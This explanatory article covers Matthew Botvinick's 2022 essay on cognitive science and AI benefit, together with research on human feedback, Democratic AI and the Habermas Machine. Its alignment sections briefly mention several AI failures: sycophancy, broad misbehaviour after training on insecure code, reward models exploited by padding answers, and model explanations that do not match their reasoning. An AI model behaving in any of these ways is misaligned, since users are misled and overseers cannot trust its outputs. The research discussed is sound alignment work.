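# Matthew Botvinick's essay "Realizing the promise of AI: a new calling for cognitive science"

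## What the essay says and where it came from

*Realizing the promise of AI: a new calling for cognitive science* (2022) is a two-page essay by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, then a research director at the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind. Botvinick claims that researchers in every discipline of cognitive science, as well as AI researchers, should work out how to develop AI for the greatest human benefit.

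The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the essay online on 20 September 2022 and in print that December, in volume 26, issue 12, pages 1013–1014. Botvinick is the sole author. This section's account of the essay is based on the published abstract, not the full text.

### The terms

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and computer science, though lists of the disciplines vary a little. The Cognitive Science Society's *Welcome address from the incoming Executive Editor of the Cognitive Science Journal* defines the subject as the "multidisciplinary study of minds and other intelligent systems" and includes education and AI among the contributing disciplines.

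Alignment means making an AI system act according to what people intend and value. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, splits the problem into a technical question, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative question about the values themselves. Progress on the technical question does not settle the normative one, because an engineer who could make a system pursue any goal would still have to choose one.

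Human-centred AI is designed and judged by what it does for people, not only by task performance. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes this standard concrete by describing a good "thought partner" as one that understands its user, behaves in ways the user can understand, and knows enough about the world for the two to work from a shared understanding. A program can do very well on a benchmark without meeting any of these criteria.

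A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training on text teaches the system what people tend to write, which is a poor guide to what they want from an assistant, so developers add human feedback. People rate or rank the system's outputs, and a separate reward model is trained to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. This feedback reflects only the raters' preferences about the outputs they saw, and a flattering answer can score well without helping anyone.

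### The abstract, step by step

Botvinick's two-sentence abstract begins with the rapid progress in AI, which he says places "a new spotlight on a long-standing question". His premise that AI is progressing rapidly has held up. According to *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 48th annual meeting, AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in areas such as competition mathematics and coding, and AI agents can independently do software work that would take a person hours of complex reasoning. The same paper describes alignment as still poorly understood.

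The question in the abstract is "how can we best develop AI to maximize its benefits to humanity?" The word "how" presupposes that AI development will continue and that people can steer it. The separate question of whether to build AI at all does not appear in the abstract. Maximizing benefits is also a higher bar than safety, because a system that never harmed anyone could still do far less good than it might have.

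Maximising anything requires a way to rank outcomes, and the abstract does not give one. Benefit could mean income, health, reported satisfaction, or getting what one would choose after some thought. "Humanity" is just as vague. Suppose one policy makes most people a little richer and a few much poorer, while another leaves everyone roughly where they started. The ranking can depend on whether one uses a total, an average, a majority vote or a rule that puts the worst off first, and Botvinick's wording does not favour any of these. "We" is also unclear, and could mean AI companies, scientists or the public at large.

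In the second sentence, Botvinick writes that answering the question in a "satisfying and timely way" is a challenge for AI research and for "all member disciplines of cognitive science". "Timely" implies that a good answer could come too late to be useful. The claim about the disciplines is modest in one respect, since a field can face a challenge it isn't equipped to meet. But by writing "all", Botvinick commits himself to a role for anthropology and linguistics as well as for psychology and neuroscience, and the abstract does not set out what any of them would do.

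Cognitive science was poorly placed for a joint effort. Two weeks after the essay appeared online, Bender (2022), in *Introduction to topiCS Volume 14, Issue 4*, observed that AI and computer science had been withdrawing from cognitive science, which they had helped to found. Bender also described a running debate about whether the field still holds together, in which one complaint was that cognitive psychology dominates it and has crowded out anthropology, philosophy and other small disciplines. *Advancing Perception in Artificial Intelligence through Principles of Cognitive Science* (2023) notes that AI practitioners lack an understanding of cognitive science and that cognitive scientists lack awareness of trends in AI. The phrase "all member disciplines" therefore fits the field as its founders conceived it better than the field as it stood in 2022.

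The list also omits economists, political scientists and lawyers, who study how to weigh and distribute benefits. None of their disciplines is a standard part of cognitive science. Researchers still disagree about whether cognitive scientists should help decide what AI is for. Botvinick had been reading well outside the field for some years before he wrote the essay.

### Botvinick's route to the question

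Botvinick trained first as a doctor. He finished his undergraduate studies at Stanford in 1989 and medical school at Cornell in 1994, according to the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*. During a psychiatry rotation at Cornell, his adviser handed him the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1980s work by the psychologist James McClelland and others on modelling the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units. He told Hartle (2019), in *Thinking Outside the Brain*, that he stayed up all night reading them. He completed a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, alongside a residency in psychiatry.

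He then taught psychiatry and psychology at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007, and psychology and neuroscience at Princeton after that. In 2015 he took a sabbatical to see what was going on at DeepMind. "I never left," he told Hartle. He formally joined the company in 2016, and by 2019 he led a neuroscience team of about 50 people.

### The usual traffic between the fields

For most of that career Botvinick studied how intelligence works, which is a different question from the essay's. Cognitive science and AI have long traded ideas about it, and Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, called the trade a "virtuous circle". Their example of an idea that passed from brains to machines is replay. When a rat rests after running a maze, its brain repeats the patterns of activity from the run. DeepMind's engineers built something similar into DQN, a program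 that learned to play Atari video games. DQN stored part of its past experience and went back over it later.

In a 2020 keynote, Botvinick discussed influence in the opposite direction, from AI to neuroscience (abstract in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, 2020). He argued that neuroscientists had paid too little attention to deep reinforcement learning, which offered them new research tools and a wide range of new hypotheses. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain the method at length in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the learner the right action. It tries different actions and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The "deep" version adds a neural network with many layers, which learns how to represent the situations it meets. That combination interested Botvinick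 because animals also have to learn what to notice and what to do at the same time.

One result shows how an engineering idea can become a hypothesis about the brain. Standard reinforcement learning represents a situation's prospects as a single number, the average expected reward. AI researchers tried representing the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities instead, and their systems learned faster. In a July 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Botvinick said his colleagues then asked whether dopamine neurons, which roughly signal how far a reward exceeds or falls short of expectation, might do the same. They worked out what recordings from these neurons should look like if they did, and existing data matched the predictions fairly clearly.

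McClelland, whose books had drawn Botvinick into science, supplies an example of the trade from the mind to the machine. His article begins on page 1047 of the same journal issue as Botvinick's essay. McClelland, in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks*, asks how a network could acquire the abilities of a Newton or a Darwin. His answer starts from how people acquire such abilities. Logic and mathematics are cultural inventions, he argues, and people master them through schooling and through working towards explicit goals, often in conversation with others. Networks would need similar immersion. They should learn from real mathematical and scientific arguments, diagrams included, and practise setting subgoals and checking their progress. He suspected that they would also need new architectures, because human goal-directed behaviour depends on control by frontal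 and parietal regions of the brain. (He was writing about the systems of 2022, which had trouble assembling an argument over many steps.)

Botvinick and McClelland both use the phrase "exciting challenge", but they mean different things. McClelland's challenge is to build networks that can emulate great scientists, which a laboratory could do without learning whether the result was good for anyone. Botvinick asks cognitive scientists to help with the purpose of the technology, a larger request than asking for ideas about how to build it. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the relationship between cognitive science and AI mainly as an exchange of theories and tools, though it includes rethinking AI ethics among the promising directions for future work.

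### From models of the mind to what people want

Botvinick's interests had begun to shift at least three years before the essay. In 2019 he told Hartle that he was exploring how AI could help people cooperate and make better decisions in their own interests, without coercion or deception. By the 2020 podcast, some members of his group had moved from traditional cognitive psychology and neuroscience to experiments on how people and AI systems interact.

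His reason, he said in that interview, was that AI research is supposed to make the world better, which he was "pretty sure" meant making life better for humans, and that goal turned out to be "horrendously complicated". Engineering cannot tell us, for example, whether people would want to go to a robot's concert, even if it played Beethoven's sonatas better than any pianist. And if two people want different things from one system, the problem belongs to economics, politics and social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many individual preferences into one group decision. His team had started reading in all of these areas, but he stressed that they were trying not to write philosophy papers and wanted to run experiments. The interview is good evidence of what he was thinking about in 2020, but weaker evidence of what he put into the two-page essay in 2022.

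Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, including Botvinick, published one of those experiments in January 2022, eight months before the essay, in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. The word "humanity" conceals how much people's views differ. Koster and colleagues write that these differences make it unclear whose preferences an AI system should follow, and they propose letting people vote.

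They tested it with an investment game. Four players each received coins, in some groups equally and in others with one player much richer than the rest. In each of ten rounds, every player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and paid back according to a rule. If the fund is split equally, each coin contributed returns 0.4 to every player. The group gains 0.6 of a coin but the contributor loses 0.6, so each player does better by letting the others contribute, and contributions did decline over the rounds. Under a "libertarian" rule, each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in, which removes the temptation to free-ride and preserves the initial inequality. Under a "liberal egalitarian" rule, payouts depend on the share of their own coins that players contribute, so a poor player who gives everything gets more from the fund than a rich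 one who gives half.

The researchers then had an AI system search for a rule that people would prefer to all of these. They trained neural networks to imitate how real participants played and voted. They then used deep reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new participants, and added the new data to the simulation. The resulting rule leaned towards liberal egalitarianism but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 66% of real participants' votes against the equal split, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one.

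The comparison most relevant to Botvinick's later claim was with a second AI-designed rule. The researchers built it in the same way but without psychological data, using simulated players that rationally maximised their own winnings instead of imitating people. When the starting coins were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. Overall, 57% of participants preferred the rule based on human behaviour, though its advantage disappeared when everyone started with the same number of coins. The result is fairly direct evidence that a system designed to benefit people can do better when its designers know how people behave.

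The experiment also shows how much the result depends on the chosen measure of success. Koster and colleagues counted a rule as better if a majority voted for it, but more than 45% of voters chose the strongest rival over the winning rule. In the most unequal groups, the winning rule had no reliable lead over that rival. Dividing coins is also easier than reconciling opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Botvinick, later worked on reconciling opinions with the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that writes statements a divided group can endorse.

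## Should cognitive science help decide what AI is for?

Botvinick's abstract doesn't specify what each discipline of cognitive science would contribute, and other researchers have made different proposals. Some want cognitive scientists to measure what people value. Others want them to develop a theory of intelligence or design wiser machines, and a few doubt that psychology is sound enough to supply either. None of them sets out to answer Botvinick, and most are writing about alignment, which is a narrower topic than how AI can benefit people.

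### Measuring what people value

AI developers already depend on psychological measurements, because they train their systems on people's ratings. In *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, a proposal for a half-day workshop, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute and four colleagues argue that cognitive scientists could help improve those measurements. They write that current methods produce "fragile, shallow alignment". AI systems often tell users what they want to hear, and a system trained further on insecure computer code can start to misbehave in settings unrelated to code.

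One of the four questions the organisers want the field to work on is what the target of alignment should be. People's values depend on context, differ between individuals and cultures, and change over time, whereas an engineer would like a target that is visible, consistent and fixed. People also have to decide what is right without knowing all the consequences of their actions or what everyone else would agree to. The organisers ask what kind of alignment could work under those conditions.

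Another question is how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones. When an AI system writes a program that its raters cannot understand, their approval is poor evidence that the program is correct or safe. Supervisors would need a way to control the system reliably with sparse or weak feedback, a problem AI researchers call scalable oversight.

The organisers also ask how contact with AI changes people's values. Developers treat human values as fixed, but earlier technologies have repeatedly changed what people value, and people now hold open-ended conversations with chatbots. A company could align a chatbot with its users' values while the chatbot was changing those values.

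The remaining question, what human feedback measures, is the closest to psychologists' existing work. They have documented for decades how an irrelevant third option can shift people's choice between two others, and how people stop searching once an option seems good enough. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to ratings of open-ended text.

Answer length shows how a bias gets from raters into a system. Raters tend to pick the longer of two answers regardless of content, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes. Suppose that two answers are equally good and that 60% of raters choose the longer one. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), developers standardly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of a difference in quality:

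P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The reward model gives the two answers scores a and b. To match the 60%, it has to score the longer answer about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), even though the two are equally good. A language model trained to get higher scores can then do so by padding its answers. More ratings would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Raters also favour whichever answer they see first, but developers can cancel that out by varying the order. They can't do the same for length, which is part of the answer, so someone has to run an experiment that changes the length and keeps the content the same.

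*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports experiments in this spirit. The researchers generated pairs of answers that isolated individual biases, then compared people's choices with those of models that stand in for human judges. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers also found a noticeable imbalance in how often the biased features appeared in the answers people chose and in those they rejected, and suggest that standard training magnifies such imbalances. Some of the fault therefore lies in the machine learning, which better psychology alone would not fix.

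Botvinick is not the first to appeal to psychologists. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that many uncertainties about alignment concern people, and that only experiments on people could resolve them. They were especially interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest debaters will beat liars. They suspected that this would happen only if the judge was good enough. Debate would help a good judge see past personal biases, but a poor judge would reward whichever debater exploited those biases.

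AI systems could not yet debate properly in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one informal trial, two experts, one honest and one lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting a judge ask questions throughout fixed the problem in a second debate. Language models can now act as the debaters, but measuring how well people judge debates still requires testing people.

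### A theory of intelligence, or a design for wisdom

Better measurement would be of little use if machines could not understand the values people reported. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised this worry in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a Quanta Magazine column published in December 2022, three months after Botvinick's essay. For example, people want AI systems to tell the truth, but they may also want them to withhold it when it would expose a private matter or put someone in danger. A machine needs humanlike concepts to learn such a value, and Mitchell considered giving machines these concepts AI's most important open problem.

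Mitchell also doubted that engineers could simply insert goals into an intelligent machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Mitchell replied that human intelligence is deeply entangled with people's goals, sense of self and culture, and that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports separating them. An intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing. She concluded that researchers cannot even define the alignment problem until they better understand what intelligence is. On this view, cognitive scientists should work on a theory of intelligence first.

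Progress since 2022 has weakened her point about concepts. Language models now routinely work out what a loosely worded request means, which is the ability she found missing. Her doubt about inserted goals has held up better. The insecure-code result suggests that engineers who train one narrow behaviour into a system can change much else besides. (It does not refute Bostrom, whose thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and not about how easily anyone could produce them.)

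If machines do need an upbringing, people can draw on their experience of raising children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik argues that parents have always faced an alignment problem. They have to raise autonomous beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Copying the parents' goals would not work, because each generation meets a slightly different environment. People also misjudge their own goals. Gopnik, for example, would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls anyway. Good caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to experiment.

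Gopnik credits this process to the abilities of children as well as caregivers. Children inherit theirs through human evolution and AI systems don't, which weakens the comparison. A company can also release an AI system to millions of people before anyone knows how it turned out. Caregiving may still be a useful source of ideas about when to give an AI system more freedom.

*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Mitchell, offers a more detailed design. It appeared in the same journal as Botvinick's essay. The article questions the assumption that today's values are the right ones, given how much values have changed even in recent history. Aligning AI with current values could make those values harder to improve, so the article proposes aligning AI with good reasoning strategies instead.

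In their account, people need wisdom for problems that analysis cannot solve, for example because two goals conflict and share no common scale. A wise person has strategies for proposing answers, such as a rule of thumb, a story about how events will unfold, or a formal risk score. They also have metacognitive strategies for managing these proposals: getting the information the proposals require, choosing between them when they conflict, and rejecting absurd results. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows more of the patient's history, considers whether his expertise fits the case, and defers to him.

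Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially poor at this kind of management. It is hard to train because developers normally reward outputs, and a judge can approve an output for the wrong reasons. They suggest, among other things, rewarding a system only when it both reports the right strategy and gives the right answer. But they acknowledge that models' explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their answers, so a model might learn to talk about humility without applying it in its reasoning.

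The proposal also doesn't remove the problem of values. "Realizing the promise of AI" gives the example of a strategy that avoids any action that risks harm according to one of several conflicting human norms. Someone still has to decide which norms count, and inaction can hurt people too.

### Reasons for doubt

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) warn, in effect, that psychology may be poorly equipped to help. They fault it for weak theories, neglect of formal skills and too much faith in experiments that merely test for effects. They also say AI researchers have a history of mistaking their artefacts for theories of the mind. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest compares AI models that predict behaviour with tide tables, which people drew up long before they understood what caused the tides. She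 and van Rooij mainly object to using AI to replace human participants or theorists. They still see fruitful ways for the fields to interact, such as studying the limits of computational models of cognition.

In an earlier paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further. They want AI to go back to supplying concepts, models and proofs for theories of the mind. They also offer a mathematical argument against building a humanlike mind through machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr Ingenia must find a program that does somewhat better than chance at picking behaviours a human might show. They prove that this task is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast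 methods for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

Van Rooij and colleagues wrote in that paper that the performance of AI systems could not scale up, but the systems have since overtaken people in areas such as competition mathematics. The theorem is about imitating human behaviour, and a program can do mathematics without imitating anyone. Researchers also don't need a humanlike machine to find out whether a product is good for its users. The argument is more useful as a warning against treating a language model's answers as evidence of what people want.

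Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has a narrower doubt. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a post on his blog Infinite Faculty, he writes that attempts to build directly on knowledge of the brain have generally not been the most effective way to improve AI. He has found the methods of cognitive science more useful, especially careful experiments. His colleague Stephanie Chan used such experiments to study how language models learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. She trained models on artificial data and varied two features of language: most words are rare, and a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. Those two features were enough to produce the ability. Lampinen is more hopeful about Botvinick's question. He writes that cognitive science could be "especially impactful" in working out how AI can help people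 most effectively, and mentions mental health, democracy and education.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize alignment research in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. They want researchers from more disciplines to work on alignment. They single out anthropology, which they think has perhaps the most theory and evidence on human values but which alignment researchers have ignored.

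Smart and colleagues drew the sample behind these percentages from papers that cite four well-known works, all closely tied to training AI on human preferences, so they were likely to find a heavy reliance on preferences. The readers who classified the papers agreed 85.5% of the time about whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time about whether it treated values as static or changing.

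### Are values stable enough to measure?

Smart and colleagues found that 90% of the papers treat values as measurable. That assumption is easier to defend if people give the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Participants picked the same response again 73.9% of the time when their preference had been strong, and 58.6% of the time when it had been slight. The other slight preferences had flipped or disappeared. Ten people is a tiny sample, but because of this difference the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

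The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a 1971 experiment in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose one gamble over another yet bid more money for the one they turned down. In *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers secretly swapped raters' choices to test whether the raters would notice. The paper warns that the circumstances in which people give feedback may shape the preferences that developers think they are recording.

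People's broad priorities may be steadier than their judgments of particular chatbot answers. Smart and colleagues describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that all cultures share a fixed set of basic values, which tend to stay the same throughout a person's adult life. They prefer psychological and ethnographic work that finds values more changeable and more dependent on circumstances. Both sides could be partly right. Someone may care about honesty for a lifetime and still waver over which of two chatbot answers is more honest. If so, developers are collecting the unstable judgments, and they might learn more from a few weighty questions than from millions of small ones.

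### Are psychology's theories strong enough?

Others share van Rooij and Guest's low opinion of psychology's theories and methods. *When AI Meets Psychology*, a review of 100 psychological studies that used AI between 2015 and 2025, found that a notable proportion were exploratory and data-driven. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen complains that researchers often build a model for one simple task, sometimes one designed around the structure they hope to find. For example, a researcher who thinks the mind works by logic will set a logic problem and then show that a logical model solves it. Such a model may be a poor guide to a mind that handles thousands of different tasks.

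A reader replied at length beneath the post. People bring a lifetime of varied experience into the laboratory, the reader argued, so a simple task can still expose how their minds work. That is a good defence of research on vision, which was the reader's example. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what people value in open-ended conversation. The psychologist Judith Fan argues that cognitive scientists have left much unexplored by avoiding open-ended tasks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*

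The field's record in AI is harder to interpret. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* says cognitive science has so far had a "limited role" in how companies develop and deploy frontier (most advanced) AI, and calls this a missed opportunity. Sacher, Michie and colleagues (2026), in *The missing discipline in AI*, likewise write that behavioural scientists are often absent from AI project teams, or join them late and informally. Developers therefore rarely check whether long use of a system makes people over-reliant, anxious or less confident. Both groups are asking for a larger role, which gives them a reason to stress how small the present one is. The role may be small because developers ignored useful knowledge, or because they found they could get a long way without it.

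Weak theories are good enough for some of the work, because predictions of people's behaviour can be useful without explaining it. Koster and colleagues designed their winning payout rule using neural networks that merely imitated how people played and voted. Correcting for length bias requires a good experiment but no deep theory of judgement. However, predictions made without an explanation can fail when conditions change, and AI may be changing them. To predict how years of talking with chatbots will affect people's values, researchers would need some idea of why people hold those values.

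### From what people want to what AI should do

Even perfect measurements of stable values would show only what people consider good, which may differ from what is objectively good. Irving and Askell make this distinction in a footnote. They take no position on whether objective good exists, but observe that nobody can yet train AI to aim for it. This is a strong practical argument for starting with what people think, because training AI on any other standard would also depend on somebody's judgement.

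Researchers go beyond description, however, as soon as they correct an answer. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs to real employers, randomly giving the applicants names that sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a response even when the CVs were otherwise identical. An AI system trained to choose as those employers did would discriminate. Most people agree that the names should not have mattered, but that is a moral premise that no one could infer from the employers' behaviour.

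Less obvious cases raise the same difficulty. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a tension between matching people's feedback and avoiding the systematic biases in it. To resolve it, developers need some view of what a better judgement would be.

Irving and Askell consider one such view, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium: the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding biases. This seems to turn the moral question back into a psychological one about what people would say under ideal conditions. But no experimenter can create those conditions, and Irving and Askell admit that the concept may not be well defined for real people. Human moral judgement is a messy product of many brain processes, and removing its errors may not reveal a rational core.

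Irving and Askell also expected people to keep disagreeing however much they reflected. A psychologist can find that 60% of a population favours some policy, but this does not establish that the majority should get its way. Irving and Askell suggested that an AI system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back to people to deliberate further.

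## How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide something together. Two months after Botvinick's essay appeared online, he and ten co-authors published an early attempt to support deliberation with a language model, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Ordinary training on human feedback treats raters as if they all wanted the same thing. This does little harm when the task is to summarise an article, but people who disagree about taxing the rich have no shared preference for a model to learn. The researchers therefore asked small groups for their opinions and trained a model to write a statement that the whole group could accept.

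This is an example of asking people what they want and building AI around the answer, so it can be interpreted as one response to the essay's question, but Bakker and colleagues don't cite the essay. Botvinick also co-authored a later discussion of the work, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cite the essay either. The 2022 paper credits him with helping to conceive the project and credits others with the experiments, training and analysis.

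### Averaging, or protecting the dissenter

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups. Each group considered a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?", and each member wrote a short opinion. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. Participants rated some of the statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the ratings to improve both models.

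Someone still has to decide how to combine the predictions. One option is to average them. Another is to look only at the least satisfied person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured arrangements that do best by whoever is worst off. Suppose the reward model predicts these scores for a group of five (the numbers are invented):

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Average | Lowest score |
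|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging picks X, which delights four people and appals the fifth. Protecting the worst-off picks Y, which everyone can live with and nobody loves.

Bakker and colleagues treated these as the two ends of a scale. For a group of n people with scores u₁ to uₙ, the value of a statement is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

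The number α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so the rule uses the nth root of the product of the scores instead. In this example, the choice switches from X to Y when α is about 0.8, and when α is 1, X gets about 4.7 and Y gets 5.

The researchers tested three settings on real groups and found no reliable difference between them. Statements chosen by averaging pleased the least satisfied member slightly more than statements chosen to protect that member. The researchers suggest that averaging was already raising the lowest scores. The model probably also offered few choices as stark as X against Y, because each statement was meant to be agreeable. Whose agreement should count is still a moral question, but this experiment gives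 no evidence that the answer changed the statements people received.

Participants agreed somewhat more with statements selected from several candidates than with single statements that the same model wrote without any selection. More than 70% of the time, they preferred the selected statements to those from versions of Chinchilla that had only been given instructions or examples. About half of the questions had split the group at the outset. In 40.8% of those cases, the main system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

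To test whether the model achieved this by writing platitudes, the researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the material it used. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on what the particular group had written.

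An example the researchers picked at random shows what a compromise could look like. Two people were broadly content with current speed limits, though one wanted some of the lower ones reduced. A third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The model's statement described the limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools. It did not adopt the third person's call for lower limits, but it included part of that person's argument by proposing to teach drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

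### From opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine is the successor to this system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, again including Botvinick, presented it in the 2024 *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the designers chose the name because Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

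A session begins with a question that has two sides, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Each participant in a group, usually of five, reports how much they agree with one side and writes three to ten sentences explaining why. A language model, called the generative model, then writes a set of candidate group statements, for instance 32. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a social choice rule combines these predicted rankings to pick the winner of a simulated election.

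The participants then rank several of the machine's statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The generative model uses the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised versions, which go through the same selection. Participants rank the revisions, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants communicate only through the machine.

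The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings of sets of four statements. They split each ranking into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them, as developers do for ordinary chatbots. This reward model also takes each person's own opinion as input, so it can give the same statement a high score for one member of a group and a low score for another. A typical chatbot's reward model gives a statement one score for everybody.

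The explainer *habermas machine*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a real session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it. It also suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had proposed. The participants' critiques led to only minor changes. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the fifth still disagreed. Because the machine can add its own proposals for people to accept or reject, "finding" common ground is a slightly misleading description.

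### Counting the rankings

The 2022 system added up people's scores for each statement. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that approach. It assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it may reward exaggeration, because someone who mildly prefers one statement can lower a rival statement's average by giving it a 1. The Habermas Machine instead uses rankings, which it combines by the Schulze method.

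The method compares every pair of statements and asks which one more people prefer. Take an invented election among five people:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

The two people in the second row and the one in the third prefer B to A, so B beats A 3 to 2. The two people in the first row and the one in the third prefer B to C, so B also beats C 3 to 2. B is the Schulze winner because it beats every rival, although only one person put it first. A count of first choices would have left A and C tied with two each and B in last place, and A would have won a run-off between them.

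Sometimes no statement beats all the others. A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. With three statements in such a circle, the Schulze method in effect disregards the narrowest of the three victories. With more statements, it compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory.

The LessWrong explainer gives two reasons for choosing the Schulze method: it handles near-copies well and somewhat resists strategic voting. A language model asked for many statements will often write the same one in slightly different words. If people could name only a first choice, three versions of A might split A's supporters and let C win. Under the Schulze method, extra copies of A neither help nor hurt it. The votes in the simulated election are predictions, so a participant who wanted to influence it strategically would have to write a misleading opinion. Tessler and colleagues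 acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere.

Rankings also have a drawback, because they record only the order of preferences and not their strength. Four of those five people prefer statement X and one prefers statement Y, so X wins 4 to 1. The fifth person gave X the lowest possible score, but this does not affect the result under the Schulze method. The method is harder to exploit than an average, but it gives a lone dissenter no special protection. The designers could replace it with a rule that gives minorities more weight without changing the rest of the system.

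### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments that Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 involved 5,734 people in the UK. The best-known result comes from a much smaller number of people, about 75 groups of six according to the Taipei Times (2024). Each group presumably had five participants and a mediator. The mediator and the machine each wrote a group statement from the same kind of written opinions, and the participants preferred the machine's first statement 56% of the time.

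That percentage is a share of comparisons, not people. The machine's statement won 56 of every 100 comparisons and the human's won 44, a modest lead for the machine. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants judged the machine's statements better at presenting the majority's position but not significantly different in how well they included the minority's.

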